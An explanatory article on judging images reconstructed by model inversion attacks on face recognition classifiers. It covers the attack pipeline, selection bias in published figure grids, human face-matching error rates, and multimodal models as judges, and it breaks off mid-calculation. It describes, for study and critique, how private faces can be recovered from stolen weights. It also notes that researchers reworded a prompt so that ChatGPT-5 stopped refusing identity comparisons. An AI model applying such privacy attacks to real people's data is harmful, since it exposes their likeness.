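# Judging reconstructed training images in model inversion attacks, and the limits of visual comparison

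## What a model inversion attack produces and what has to be judged

A model inversion attack tries to reconstruct a machine learning model's training data from the trained model. Researchers study it mostly on face recognition models, which are trained on photographs of real people. The attack produces a batch of synthetic portraits for each person targeted. The attacker has never seen the photographs, so someone else has to judge whether the portraits show the right people, which is difficult.

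Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2022), in *Plug & Play Attacks*, compare the attacker to a phantom sketch artist who draws faces from what a model has learned. One of their concerns is that a leaked face-unlock model from a phone may reveal what the owner looks like, even if the owner's name isn't leaked with it.

### The classifier and the attacker

The model under attack, or target model, is a classifier, a neural network that takes an image and outputs a score for each label. In face recognition, each label stands for one person. The scores, which researchers usually call confidences, add up to 1, and the label with the highest score is the prediction.

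An engineer trains such a classifier on a private training set of photographs, each labeled with the person in it. A training program runs each batch of photographs through the network, measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, and adjusts the network's weights slightly to reduce the error. Struppek and colleagues trained on 90% of their photographs, going through them 100 times, and held back the rest for testing. One of their networks, a ResNet-152, correctly classified 93.74% of the held-back photographs from one collection of celebrities and 86.78% from another, larger one. The finished network stores only weights, not image files. It remains an open question how much of a person's appearance someone can recover from those weights.

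What a model inversion attack produces depends first on the attacker's access to the model. *MIBench* (Qiu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can therefore compute gradients, which show how a small change in each pixel of an image would affect each of the model's scores. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the confidence scores, and a label-only attacker sees only the top-scoring label. Eight of the twelve attacks in the benchmark are white-box.

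The attacker also picks a label to attack, called the target class, and may know nothing about the person it represents. The attacker usually has an auxiliary dataset, also called the public dataset, which contains public images of the same general kind but of other people. *SoK* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks that reconstruct training data, distinguishes an attacker who knows only that the private set contains faces from one who already has pictures of the particular person. The second attacker would have much less left to find out.

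### From pixels to a generator

The simplest model inversion attack picks a label, starts from any image, and changes the pixels until the model's score for that label goes up. An attack published in 2014 inferred patients' genetic markers from a model that suggests doses of the drug warfarin. A year later, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart applied model inversion to faces in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*. They trained three small networks on 40 people with ten greyscale pictures each, started from a blank image, and adjusted the pixel values for up to 5,000 steps. The attack recovered sharp, recognisable features from the simplest network but only a blur from the deepest. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2019) tried the same method on modern deep networks and got meaningless patterns, though the target model assigned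 them to the right person every time. They therefore searched only among images that look like faces, and they introduced the scoring method that most later papers use. Chen, Kahla and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks*, used the target model's outputs to shape the set of candidate faces, and recovered a range of images for each person rather than the single image earlier attacks had sought. Struppek and colleagues instead showed that one ready-made source of faces works against many target models, and at much higher resolution.

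That source of faces is a generator, a network that turns a short vector of numbers, the latent code, into a realistic image. It usually comes from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which two networks train against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. After training, almost any latent code gives a plausible face, and a small change to the code changes the face slightly. The attacker can therefore search over latent codes instead of every possible arrangement of pixels. Struppek and colleagues search over 512 numbers.

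Their attack is a good one to follow through, because many later papers run it unchanged.

1. The attacker trains a generator on the auxiliary dataset, or downloads one. Struppek and colleagues downloaded theirs.
2. The attacker draws 2,000 random latent codes, turns them into faces, and runs the faces through the target model. For each target class, the 200 codes with the highest scores go forward. At this stage the faces are all strangers, some of whom happen to score a little better than the others.
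3. Now the codes move. The generator makes an image of 1024 × 1024 pixels. The attack cuts out the middle, shrinks it to the 224 × 224 that the target model expects, crops it slightly at random, and reads the score for the target class. The gradient gives the direction in which to shift the code so that the score rises. This goes on for 50 rounds, or 70 for the harder targets, while the weights of both networks stay fixed.
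4. By the end nearly every image scores close to 1.0, so the score no longer separates good from bad. The attacker therefore cuts 100 random patches from each image, averages the scores of the patches, and keeps the 50 images with the highest average.

The images that survive the last step, selection, are the reconstructions. That step is there because high confidence is a poor sign of likeness. Struppek and colleagues show three images that their target model assigned to one person with scores near 1.0, although none of the three shares that person's features. When the same images were cropped at random, they scored almost zero. In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang, Lan and colleagues (2026) followed attacks step by step against classifiers with certain privacy defences. Confidence rose early to almost its maximum, while the distance to the nearest real photograph of the target person, as measured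 by a recognition network, hardly fell.

### The objective

The formula behind the third step makes it easier to see how this can happen. Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, write the version common to most recent attacks as

$$w^* = \arg\min_{w} \big( -\log P_T(y \mid G(w)) + \lambda \, L_{\text{prior}}(w) \big)$$

Here $w$ is the latent code, $G(w)$ the image the generator makes from it, $y$ the target class, and $P_T(y \mid G(w))$ the probability the target model assigns to $y$ for that image. The attack looks for the code $w^*$ that minimizes the whole expression.

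The first term, the identity loss, is the negative logarithm of the target model's confidence. If the model gives the target class a probability of 0.01, the term is about 4.6. At 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.99 it is nearly zero. The second term, the prior loss, penalises images that look unreal. In *The Secret Revealer*, Zhang and colleagues used the discriminator for this, with a larger penalty for images it scored as less like real photographs. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between realism and confidence. With too little weight on realism, the search can drift towards odd patterns that happen to score well, and with too much, it produces a realistic face that doesn't match any particular person.

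Papers vary both terms. The slope of the identity loss with respect to the target class's raw score (the score before the network converts it into a probability) is $P_T - 1$, where $P_T$ is the target class's probability. The loss therefore pushes an image about a hundred times harder at a probability of 0.01 than at 0.99. As the push weakens, early features of a badly chosen starting face can remain in the image. Struppek and colleagues replaced the logarithm with a distance from hyperbolic geometry that keeps pushing at high confidence. They also dropped the discriminator because, they argued, it pulls every image towards the auxiliary dataset and away from the target person. When they put it back as a test, all but one of their main measures got worse.

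The formula doesn't measure resemblance to a person, and it couldn't, because the attacker has no photograph to compare with. A reconstruction can resemble the person only through what the target model learned about telling that person from the others, and a classifier doesn't need to learn more than that. If only one man in the training set has a red beard, a network could recognise him quite well by the beard and might contain little information about his nose.

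### The datasets

Experiments use photographs that are already public and treat some of them as private. Four collections account for most of the work on faces.

| Dataset | Contents | Usual role |
|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub | 106,863 photographs of 530 celebrities | private training set |
| CelebA | 202,599 photographs of 10,177 people, of whom 1,000 usually serve as private classes | private training set, with the remaining people sometimes as auxiliary data |
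| FFHQ | 70,000 high-quality photographs of faces | auxiliary dataset |
| MetFaces | 1,336 portraits taken from works of art | auxiliary dataset |

Who appears in each dataset matters more than how many images it contains. Chen and colleagues, for instance, used 30,027 CelebA images of 1,000 people as the private set and 30,000 images of other people as the auxiliary set. Because no target person appears in both sets, the generator can learn what faces look like in general without training on the faces it is meant to help recover.

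The collections also differ in framing. FFHQ pictures show the whole head with some background, whereas FaceScrub and CelebA pictures are mostly tight crops of the face. A generator trained on FFHQ therefore produces hair, clothes and scenery that were not in the target model's training data. MetFaces pictures differ even more from that data, and the attack tends to do worse with them.

### Four claims about one image

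Suppose a firm trains a door-entry classifier on a dozen badge photographs of each of its 300 employees. Someone steals the weights and runs a model inversion attack on the class for Ines, an accountant. The best reconstruction shows a woman of about fifty with a broad forehead, dark eyebrows and a grey fringe, standing in front of a hedge.

The image would look like a face even if the attack had failed completely, because the generator makes a face out of almost any latent code.

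To judge whether the image looks like Ines, someone has to compare it with reference photographs, which are real pictures of her. Say that most of her colleagues recognise her at once and one is not sure. The image then has class-level likeness, meaning that it resembles the way she generally looks without copying any one picture. Most researchers in the field aim for this. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, say a successful attack should produce images that are realistic and varied and that describe each private class accurately. Struppek and colleagues state that they are not trying to recreate the original training photographs.

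The image does not reproduce a training photograph. Ines wears glasses and stands against a white wall in all twelve of her badge pictures. A reconstruction that matched one of those pictures, glasses and wall included, would be sample-level recovery, a much stronger result. The phrase "reconstructing training data", common in this literature, does not distinguish between the two results.

Two experiments make it hard to treat a good likeness as a sign that a training photograph has leaked, or a poor one as a sign that none could. In *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) trained face classifiers after deleting more than 97% of the pixels in every training photograph, and the attack did not do significantly worse. They also trained a network on photographs with randomly shuffled labels, so that it could succeed only by memorising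 each picture. It learned 99.6% of them, and the attack recovered nothing useful. A shuffled class has no common appearance for the attack to find, so we can infer little from this failure about whether some other method could extract the memorised pictures.

A thief who has the firm's staff page open could probably use the reconstruction to identify Ines, since it might narrow 300 candidates to three. Without a list of candidates, even a good likeness would show only a stranger's face. Fredrikson and colleagues include such a list in their definition, under which the attacker succeeds by picking the victim out of a set of faces that includes the victim. A poor likeness might still be enough to pick a person out of 300 if it gets one rare feature right, such as a scar across the chin.

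### Who judges, and where the likeness came from

A person can judge a reconstruction by comparing it with the reference photographs. A careful test includes decoys, images of someone else, to measure how often the person wrongly accepts an image. A multimodal model, a general model that reads both images and text, can make the same comparison. Most papers use an evaluation classifier, a network separate from the target model, and report attack accuracy, the share of reconstructions that the classifier assigns to the target class. Others measure distances between face embeddings, the vectors that a face recognition network assigns to images. Two images with nearby vectors are supposed to show the same person. These judges often disagree. A false positive is a reconstruction that one judge accepts as the target person but the judge used as the reference rejects.

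But none of them can tell from the image alone where a likeness came from. The hedge behind Ines must have come from the generator, since her badge pictures contain no hedge. The target model may have learned the grey fringe from her photographs, or the generator may give a similar fringe to many women of her age. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) conclude from a successful reconstruction that the model exposed recognisable information about its training data, such as facial geometry. That conclusion follows only if the likeness came from the target model rather than the generator.

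*The Secret Revealer* tests how much of an attack's success comes from the target model. Zhang and colleagues compared their full attack with a version that produced realistic faces from public data alone, without using the target model. When neither version had any other information about the target people, the full attack matched 28% to 46% of them and the other version matched none, so the matches had to come from the target model. When both versions were also given a private photograph of the target person with the middle of the face blanked out, the full attack reached 78% to 82% and the version without the target model reached 34%. In that setting, about a third of the faces would have come out right from the visible part of the photograph and a general knowledge of faces, with no leak from the classifier.

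For Ines, the corresponding test would be to retrain the door-entry classifier without her pictures and attack the new model, starting from the same latent codes but optimising them towards another employee's class. If the attack still produces a woman with dark eyebrows and a grey fringe in front of the hedge, the stolen weights contributed little to the original reconstruction.

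## Comparing reconstructions with photographs of the target person

Most papers on model inversion include a grid of faces. Each column belongs to one target class, with a real photograph of the person at the top and one reconstruction from each attack below it. *Re-thinking Model Inversion Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, by Nguyen, Chandrasegaran and colleagues, has a typical grid. It shows the private photographs, then a row from the attack of Chen and colleagues, then three rows from improved versions of that attack. Each attack's accuracy is printed beside its row, with 80.53% for the original and 92.93% for the best version. The reader is supposed to look down a column, see the faces get closer to the photograph, and take this as confirmation of the numbers.

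A grid of faces is too small to show a rise of 12.4 percentage points in success rate reliably, because in a row of ten faces that amounts to about one extra success. Somebody also chose the ten faces, so they may not be representative.

### What the maker of the grid decides

Whoever makes a grid of reconstructions and photographs must choose which people to show, since it has room for perhaps eight of the hundreds in the private training set. Attacks do better on some people than on others, so this choice can affect how successful an attack looks. An attack that failed on 90% of the 530 people in FaceScrub would still succeed on 53, enough to fill six grids.

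The choice of reconstruction also affects the comparison, because an attack usually produces more than one. Struppek and colleagues keep 50 per person. Qiu and colleagues run the same attack in their benchmark but keep the best five of a larger pool, ranked by the target model's score. When they enlarged the pool from 20 candidates to 50 and changed nothing else, attack accuracy rose from 43.3% to 49.6%, although the error bars, about seven points either way, overlap. If a paper shows its own attack's best image out of 50 next to a rival attack's only image, some of the difference between them may come from the size of the pool.

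The choice of reference photograph leaves even more room for selection. FaceScrub holds about 200 photographs per person, and CelebA about 30 for each of the 1,000 people usually attacked. Two hundred photographs of a celebrity show several haircuts and a wide range of expressions. If the reconstruction has short hair, a half-smile and a head turned slightly to the left, whoever makes the figure can probably find a photograph to match. The two pictures then agree on hair, expression and pose because someone searched for a matching photograph, but the reader attributes the agreement to the attack.

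Both cropping a reconstruction and leaving it uncropped can make it seem more convincing than it should. At high resolution, the benchmark of Qiu and colleagues crops FFHQ pictures to the central 800 of 1,024 pixels in each direction. In a figure, using this crop for both faces puts their eyes and mouths in the same places and at the same size, which makes any two faces look more alike. It also removes the hedge behind Ines, the accountant in the door-entry example, which is the clearest sign that the generator invented part of the picture. Without the crop, the picture looks more like a snapshot of a real person, and a reader may give it more credit for that reason alone.

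### The best of 20

Suppose the attack on Ines's class has failed completely, and all it produces is unrelated women of about her age and colouring. Suppose also that a reader who sees one of these faces beside her photograph accepts it as a likeness 5% of the time. The reader rejects all of 20 such faces with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one of them passes is

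$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

With five candidates the chance is 23%, and with 50 it is 92%.

The 5% is invented, but it isn't unreasonably high. Ho and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0, a multimodal model, on real photographs of different people, and it classified them as the same person 4.41% of the time. The rate would presumably be higher for strangers who share the target's sex, age and colouring. The weaker assumption is that the 20 faces are independent. An attack pushes all its candidates towards the same score, so they may end up looking alike. If they were near copies, the chance of at least one match would stay close to 5%. For a real attack, the chance lies between 5% and the figure for independent faces.

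Selection also makes a good column weaker evidence that the attack works. Suppose a true reconstruction of Ines would pass 90% of the time and an image from a failed attack would pass 5% of the time. If the maker picks one image blindly and it passes, that result is 18 times as likely under a working attack as under a failed one. If the maker shows the best of 20, a working attack almost always passes and a failed one passes 64% of the time, so a pass is only about 1.6 times as likely under a working attack.

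Choosing which classes to show is similarly misleading. If each face has a 5% chance of passing, a failed attack on everyone in FaceScrub would give about 26 or 27 passing faces from a single image per person, enough to fill three grids of eight. With the best of 20 images for each person, about 340 classes would pass. If the maker of a grid instead drew eight classes at random before looking at any images, all eight columns would pass only about 3% of the time, even with the best of 20 in each.

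### A rule for selecting

Wen and colleagues observe that existing attacks generate extra images and then report the ones that best match the target dataset, which uses information the attacker doesn't have. They propose a definition that requires an attack to deliver as many reconstructions as there are training images. The attack may generate more and select among them, but it can't use any information about the private images to select them. They limit the number of reconstructions because an attack that output every possible arrangement of pixels would include the whole training set and reveal nothing.

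A paper can select reconstructions by the target model's confidence because the attacker has the model. A thief who has stolen the weights of the door-entry model can rank the candidates the same way and arrive at the picture of Ines that the paper prints. But the thief can't rank them by eye against her badge photographs, because those are what the attack is trying to recover. Anyone who selects images for a figure by comparing them with her photographs is using the private data to complete the attack.

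Choosing the image that looks most like the target can account for the whole likeness. If someone draws 2,000 random faces from the generator, without using the target model, and picks the one that looks most like Ines, it may be quite a good likeness even though the classifier leaked nothing. Choosing one image out of 2,000 can carry up to 11 bits of information about the badge photographs ($\log_2 2000 \approx 11$), and a little over 8 bits is enough to single out one employee among 300.

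A permitted selection method can still choose poor reconstructions. In *Confidently Wrong*, Zhang and colleagues showed classifiers photographs of people who weren't in their training data. The highest confidence averaged 0.42 for the undefended classifier and 0.90 for one with a defence called negative label smoothing. If a model is that confident about strangers, ranking reconstructions by its confidence may hardly separate Ines from anyone else. The figure will then look poor, as it should, because the attacker would have got the same pictures.

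Instead of choosing one picture, a thief could show all 20 to one of Ines's colleagues, who might recognise her in one of them. That would be a real leak, and a best-of-20 figure would describe it fairly. But the colleague would also have 20 chances to recognise someone by mistake. A fair test would include batches of 20 made for other people and count how often the colleague sees Ines in those.

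In one experiment, Wen and colleagues compared reconstructions with the private images. They attacked models trained on six datasets of different sizes and, for each dataset, kept the 1,000 reconstructions closest to their targets pixel by pixel. They then asked GPT-4o which of the six versions looked most like the real picture. The comparison can still be informative about which dataset size leads to more leakage, because they selected images in the same way for all six, but the selected images don't show what an attacker would end up with.

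### What the eye notices first

Sex, skin tone, hair, rough age, pose and expression are visible in a thumbnail. The width of a nose or the distance between the eyes takes more effort to compare, and a reader who glances down eight columns probably doesn't compare them, so a column looks right if the broad features agree.

Too many people share these traits for a match to identify the target. Sorting people by sex, five age bands, four hair colours and three skin tones gives 120 types. If the people in FaceScrub were spread evenly, each type would have four or five, but they surely aren't, so the common types would have many more. The 70,000 pictures in FFHQ would average nearly 600 per type, so a generator trained on them has many examples to draw on when producing a woman of fifty with dark eyebrows and a grey fringe.

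Pose and expression are even less useful because they vary between photographs of the same person. Ines smiles in some of her badge pictures and not in others. Hair and apparent age also change, though more slowly. Ho and colleagues prompt their multimodal judge to allow for ageing, lighting, hairstyle and glasses, which are much of what a reader relies on at a glance.

The broad features are more useful for ruling out a match than for confirming one. If the reconstruction for Ines's class shows a man of 25, the attack has failed on that image, and there is no need to compare finer features. A match on the broad features is weak evidence of success, partly because the attack can produce one easily. Struppek and colleagues' attack starts only from random faces that already score well for the target class. A classifier would probably score middle-aged women above young men for Ines, so the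 starting faces may already match her age and sex.

### Some published figures

The main grid in Nguyen and colleagues shows that the attacks produce believable faces, and readers can check it for obvious failures. But its caption gives no rule for choosing the people or the images, so the grid can't show how often the faces resemble the right people.

Nguyen and colleagues chose the images for another figure in the same paper more carefully. They drew three people from CelebA at random, with a random private photograph of each, and printed the closest reconstruction next to it, so the private data did guide that choice. For two of the three people, even the closest image from the older attack looked like someone else. This failure is more convincing because the selection favored the attack. The lower half of the figure presents the improved attack's reconstructions as close to all three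 people, but that result is less convincing because they were selected the same way.

A figure can also consist of failures. Ho and colleagues open with reconstructions that the evaluation classifier assigned to the target person with confidences between 0.91 and 1.00, but that don't look like that person, according to the caption. A few such images are enough to refute the idea that a high score guarantees a likeness. They don't show how common the problem is, since anyone free to choose the images can fill a grid with failures as easily as with successes. A poorly matched reference photograph can also make a reconstruction look like a failure. Even when real photographs showed the same person, Gemini 2.0 answered "no" in 3.16% of comparisons.

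Nguyen and colleagues show six failures of this kind and report that 26.7% of 1,500 reconstructions scored well on the target model but poorly on a second classifier. This figure measures disagreement between two classifiers, so some of those images might still look like the right person.

Qiu and colleagues write in the caption of their comparison of attacks that the images need only exhibit "discriminative characteristics" of the original category. This reasonably describes what the attacks aim for, but it is an easy standard to meet. A grey fringe might be a discriminative characteristic of Ines among 300 employees, but plenty of other women have one.

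### A fair comparison

A fair grid shows classes drawn at random before anyone has looked at the results. Each column needs more than two pictures.

| Picture in the column | How to choose it | What the reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Four or five reference photographs | at random from all photographs of the person | whether the likeness survives a change of hair, pose and lighting |
| Reconstruction | by the target model's confidence, or at random | what an attacker would actually get |
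| Starting image | the generator's output for the same latent code before optimisation | how much of the likeness was there from the start |
| Closest auxiliary face | the nearest to the reconstruction, by a face embedding from a network that the attack didn't use | whether the generator has more or less copied a public face |
| Decoy | a reconstruction for another person of the same sex, age and colouring, selected in the same way | how easily a wrong face passes |

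Some researchers already use random selection and show several photographs of each person when they collect ratings. Ho and colleagues paired each reconstruction with four random photographs of the person. Qiu and colleagues drew 60 classes at random for a user study and showed five photographs for each. Doing the same in a figure would take little extra work.

The decoy is probably the most useful addition. It should come from the same attack, because generated faces have a common look and a reader could tell a real photograph from the reconstruction by skin texture. It helps to print the decoy and the reconstruction in random order, with the answer at the end of the caption. If readers choose the decoy about as often as the reconstruction, the column shows only a type of person.

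If an attack preselects its starting faces by score, it has already used the target model, so a face drawn without selection is a cleaner baseline. The starting image and the closest auxiliary face provide only a first check on what the generator supplies. Measuring that contribution requires proper controls.

Even a fair grid is a small sample. If all eight randomly drawn columns pass, the true pass rate could still be as low as 69% (the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). Readers would also make some mistakes, as people ordinarily do when matching strangers' faces, and their answers on the decoys give some idea of how many.

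### Why the figures are worth keeping

Wen and colleagues object that visual comparison is subjective and gives no number, yet their own argument against attack accuracy relies on pictures. They ran the early attack of Fredrikson and colleagues and printed results that look like random noise, although an evaluation classifier had assigned each one to its target class with a confidence above 0.9. A reader who saw only the scores would have taken them for successes.

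Qiu and colleagues tested a white-box and a black-box version of an attack called Mirror. At 224 × 224 pixels, the black-box version had the higher attack accuracy, 61.1% against 34.8%, although it has less access to the model. The average distance to the real photographs, measured with a face recognition network, was 1.049 for both versions, but the black-box faces in the printed figure were visibly abnormal. In the user study, 160 people picked the three reconstructions most similar to the photographs. They chose 49.3% of the white-box images and 2.7% of the black-box ones.

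After seeing the pictures, Qiu and colleagues looked for a cause. The black-box search had probably damaged the generator's intermediate codes, which control the image layer by layer. When they searched over the ordinary latent codes instead, the faces looked normal again, but the share of images for which the evaluation classifier put the right person among its top five hardly changed, from 86.2% to 88.0%. The problem did show up in the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the overall statistics of two sets of images and is lower for a closer match. It was 92.4 for the black-box version and 59.6 for the white-box one, though that difference alone would not have shown what was wrong with the faces.

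Pictures also help readers interpret scores that disagree. Smith and colleagues scored the same set of saved face reconstructions with two evaluation classifiers and got attack accuracies of 43.0% and 90.1%.

Visual comparison is much more reliable when the experimenter has planted a distinctive feature in the training images. Wen and colleagues trained a classifier on a mixture of ordinary faces and faces with a black square, 16 pixels wide, in the bottom right corner. They then ran DeepInversion, an attack that uses no auxiliary images, and the square appeared clearly in the reconstructions. A stranger's face can resemble the target person by chance, but a black square is unlikely to appear in the right corner by chance. Since there were no auxiliary images to supply the square, it must have come from the target model.

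## Human raters and multimodal models as judges

Researchers can turn visual comparison into a number by asking many people the same question about many reconstructions. How to interpret that number depends on how good people are at the task. Raters in a model inversion study usually have to compare pictures of people they have never met, and psychologists have found that people are much worse at this than at recognising people they know. Most people easily recognise a friend, even in a bad photograph, and may therefore overestimate their ability with faces in general.

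### Matching strangers' faces

*The Glasgow Face Matching Test* (Burton, White and McNeill, 2010) measured how well people can tell whether two photos show the same person. Viewers judged 168 pairs of faces in conditions that were about as easy as possible. Everyone faced the camera in good light, and photos of the same person were taken only minutes apart with different cameras. Both faces stayed in view, so viewers didn't have to remember them. Even so, 300 people averaged 89.9% correct. On a shorter version with the 40 hardest pairs, the average was 81.3%, where guessing would give 50%.

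Everyday photographs are harder. For *Variability in photos of the same face*, Jenkins, White and colleagues (2011) shuffled 20 photographs each of two Dutch celebrities and asked British viewers who didn't know either woman to sort them into one pile per person. The viewers made a median of 7.5 piles, and nobody made the correct two. Dutch viewers who knew the women had little trouble. The British viewers seldom put different women in one pile, but mostly split photographs of the same woman across several, because a new hairstyle or different lighting can make someone look like a new person to a stranger.

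Professional experience doesn't seem to help much. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) had Australian passport officers compare photographs with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photographs that showed someone else and rejected 6% of those that showed the right person. Officers with long service did no better than recent recruits.

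So a rater who has never met Ines may reject a good reconstruction because her hair looks different in the badge photographs, or accept a poor one because it shows a woman of the same general type. Her colleagues would make fewer of both mistakes. Experiments on FaceScrub and CelebA probably mix raters who know the target's face with raters who don't, because the targets are celebrities and each rater knows only some of them.

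The error rates from these studies don't apply to reconstructions. The psychologists used real photographs, whereas a reconstruction has generated skin and hair, and the attack has already pushed it towards the target class. So a study of reconstructions has to measure its raters' mistakes on reconstructions.

### Choosing the closer picture or recognising the person

Some user studies ask which attack's picture looks closer to the target. In the study by Qiu and colleagues, for example, 160 people picked the three most similar reconstructions. One advantage of this question is that raters who tend to say yes can't inflate the result, because everyone has to pick something.

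But the question produces a winner even when none of the candidates looks like the target. Suppose one attack on Ines's class produces an image of a young blonde woman, and another produces an image of a dark-haired woman of about fifty who otherwise looks nothing like Ines. The second would get nearly all the votes, although an employee would not recognise either woman as Ines.

Other studies have raters judge whether the reconstruction shows the same person as the photographs. This is closer to what a privacy study needs to measure, but the result depends on how readily the raters say yes. One rater might accept any reasonable resemblance, while another might require specific features, such as the nose, to match.

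A line-up partly avoids both problems. In 2015, Fredrikson and colleagues tested one with workers on Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each worker saw a reconstruction and five photographs, and either picked the person who seemed to match or answered that none did. The right person was missing from a fifth of the line-ups, so the researchers could count how often workers picked somebody anyway. In a tenth of the tasks, they replaced the reconstruction with a real photograph to see how well workers could do at best. Skilled workers identified people from the best reconstructions more than 95% of the time. However, the other faces in each line-up came at random from a set of only 40 people, so a worker could often have found the right one from sex, hair and the outline of the face.

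### A yes-rate from crowd workers

An early version of the paper by Ho and colleagues, from May 2025, reported much larger yes-or-no studies with 400 participants each. For each question, a participant saw a reconstruction beside four real photographs of the target and had 60 seconds to decide whether they showed the same person. There were 4,240 questions on FaceScrub, eight for each of its 530 celebrities.

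Three different judges have scored one setup from that paper. It uses the attack by Struppek and colleagues against a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, with a generator trained on FFHQ. The crowd workers accepted 67.50% of the reconstructions.

It doesn't follow that about two thirds of the reconstructions show the right person. Let $t$ be the share that are true likenesses, $h$ the rate at which workers accept a true likeness, and $d$ the rate at which they accept a wrong face. The overall yes-rate $y$ is then

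$$y = h\,t + d\,(1 - t), \qquad \text{so} \qquad t = \frac{y - d}{h - d}$$

Only $y$ comes directly from the workers' answers about reconstructions. To measure $d$, workers must also judge decoys in the same way. The table below shows how much the result depends on $d$, assuming that workers accept 90% of true likenesses.

| Yes-rate on decoys | Share of true likenesses implied by a yes-rate of 67.50% |
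|---|---|
| 5% | 74% |
| 30% | 63% |
| 50% | 44% |
| 60% | 25% |
| 65% | 10% |

A false-acceptance rate of 60% is plausible for crowd workers, even though the passport officers' rate was 14%. The officers had a live person in front of them and a professional reason to say no. A crowd worker has a minute, no reason to be strict, and four photographs that already differ from each other in hair and lighting, so one more difference is easy to excuse. The relevant decoys are also the attack's own failures, which are often the right sex, age and colouring. The yes-rate on reconstructions doesn't measure how many of those failures the workers accepted, which could be 5% or 60%.

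Having several people rate each image also matters. If each of the 4,240 questions went to one person, 400 participants would answer ten or eleven each, and a "no" could mean either a poor likeness or a tired rater. With several answers per image, a researcher can see whether raters disagree about a few difficult images or about nearly all of them.

### Gemini as the judge

In the current version of the paper, Ho and colleagues use Gemini 2.0 Flash, Google's multimodal model, as the judge. Gemini receives a single picture containing the reconstruction, labelled "Image A", four randomly chosen photographs of the target, labelled "Set B", and a printed question about whether they show the same individual. The accompanying text tells Gemini that it is an expert in face recognition, that it should allow for differences such as ageing and hairstyle, and that it must answer yes or no. These instructions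 lean towards yes, since they list reasons why one person might look different in two pictures but no reasons why two people might look alike.

Gemini costs far less than a crowd. Each query costs about three hundredths of a cent, and judging 71,880 reconstructions cost around $20.75.

Ho and colleagues first tested several models on pairs of real photographs for which they knew the right answers. Some pairs showed the same person and others showed different people.

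| Judge | Same person: accepted | Different people: accepted | Refused to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0, FaceScrub | 93.84% | 4.41% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0, CelebA | 94.88% | 8.25% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5VL, FaceScrub | 88.51% | 5.50% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-5, original wording | 17.50% | 0.09% | 77–80% |
| ChatGPT-5, without identity wording | 95.19% | 5.57% | 1–2% |

In the first row, Gemini's reported rate of wrong rejections is 3.16%, which adds up to only 97% with the 93.84%, and there were no refusals to account for the rest. One of the two figures is probably a misprint, and the true rate of wrong rejections may be 6.16%.

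ChatGPT-5 refused most of the questions, as commercial models often do when asked to compare faces. When it did answer the original question, it accepted 87% of the same-person pairs and only 0.4% of the different-person pairs, though the pairs it agreed to judge may have been unusual. After Ho and colleagues removed the wording about identity, it answered nearly everything and did about as well as Gemini. The preference for Gemini therefore rests mainly on how often it answers. A company can change that in its next version, and researchers who want to repeat an old evaluation would then need another judge.

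On the ResNet-18 setup, Gemini accepted 28.37% of the reconstructions, and this figure is fairly stable. Gemini 2.5 accepted 29.08%. Three runs with the same settings averaged 28.22%, with a standard deviation of 0.30 points, and three with different reference photographs averaged 27.93%, with a standard deviation of 0.38. Varying the number of reference photographs between two and five made a little more difference, with a standard deviation of 1.82.

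The wording of the question matters more. Ho and colleagues tried three versions with the same meaning, for example "show the same person" in place of "depict the same individual". The results averaged 29.19% with a standard deviation of 3.21 points, which means the highest and lowest were at least 5.5 points apart.

That is small compared with the gap between 28% and 91%, but some of the paper's comparisons rest on smaller differences. The attack on a second target model, MaxViT, scores 11.91 points lower than the attack on the ResNet-18 under the evaluation classifier, but 1.82 points higher under Gemini. Ho and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier can rank two attacks in the wrong order. They gave Gemini the same wording for both attacks, so the comparison is fair in that respect, but another wording might well reverse a difference of 1.82 points. It would not reproduce the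 classifier's large gap unless it affected the two sets of images very differently.

None of this stability shows that Gemini is right about reconstructions. A judge that answered no every time would be perfectly stable.

### Three verdicts on one setup

| Judge | Question | Reconstructions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation classifier | Which of the 530 people is this? | 91.39% |
| Crowd workers | Is this the person in these four photographs? | 67.50% |
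| Gemini 2.0 | Is this the person in these four photographs? | 28.37% |

The evaluation classifier must assign each image one of 530 labels, with no option for "none of these". An image that only vaguely resembles one celebrity still gets that celebrity's label if it looks even less like the other 529. A person or a multimodal model given four photographs for comparison can reject the image outright.

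That doesn't explain why the crowd workers and Gemini disagree, since they answered nearly the same question. If they judged comparable sets of images, they disagreed on at least 39 of every 100, and Gemini rejected at least 58% of the images that the workers accepted.

Part of the gap could come from workers accepting wrong faces too readily. Under the earlier table's assumptions, if they said yes to about 59% of wrong faces, the crowd's estimate would fall to Gemini's 28%. But Gemini could also be too strict. Its good record on real photographs doesn't rule this out, because a true reconstruction may have smooth skin, a slightly wrong jaw or a stray background that a real photograph of the person would not. People who know the person may look past such flaws. Deciding between these explanations requires comparing Gemini with people on the same reconstructions.

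### Checking Gemini against people

In their supplement, Ho and colleagues compared Gemini's judgments with people's. They had four people judge each of 300 reconstructions, 30 from each of ten setups. They kept the 215 images on which at least three people agreed, and treated the majority's answer as correct. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the images that people had accepted and 22.88% of those that people had rejected.

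Only one set of counts fits the percentages. People accepted 62 of the 215 images, and Gemini accepted 59 of those. People rejected the other 153, and Gemini accepted 35 of those.

The 85 images that dropped out were ties, with two people saying yes and two saying no. That is 28% of the sample, which is a lot. If four raters each say yes at random with probability $p$, the chance of a tie is

$$6p^2(1-p)^2$$

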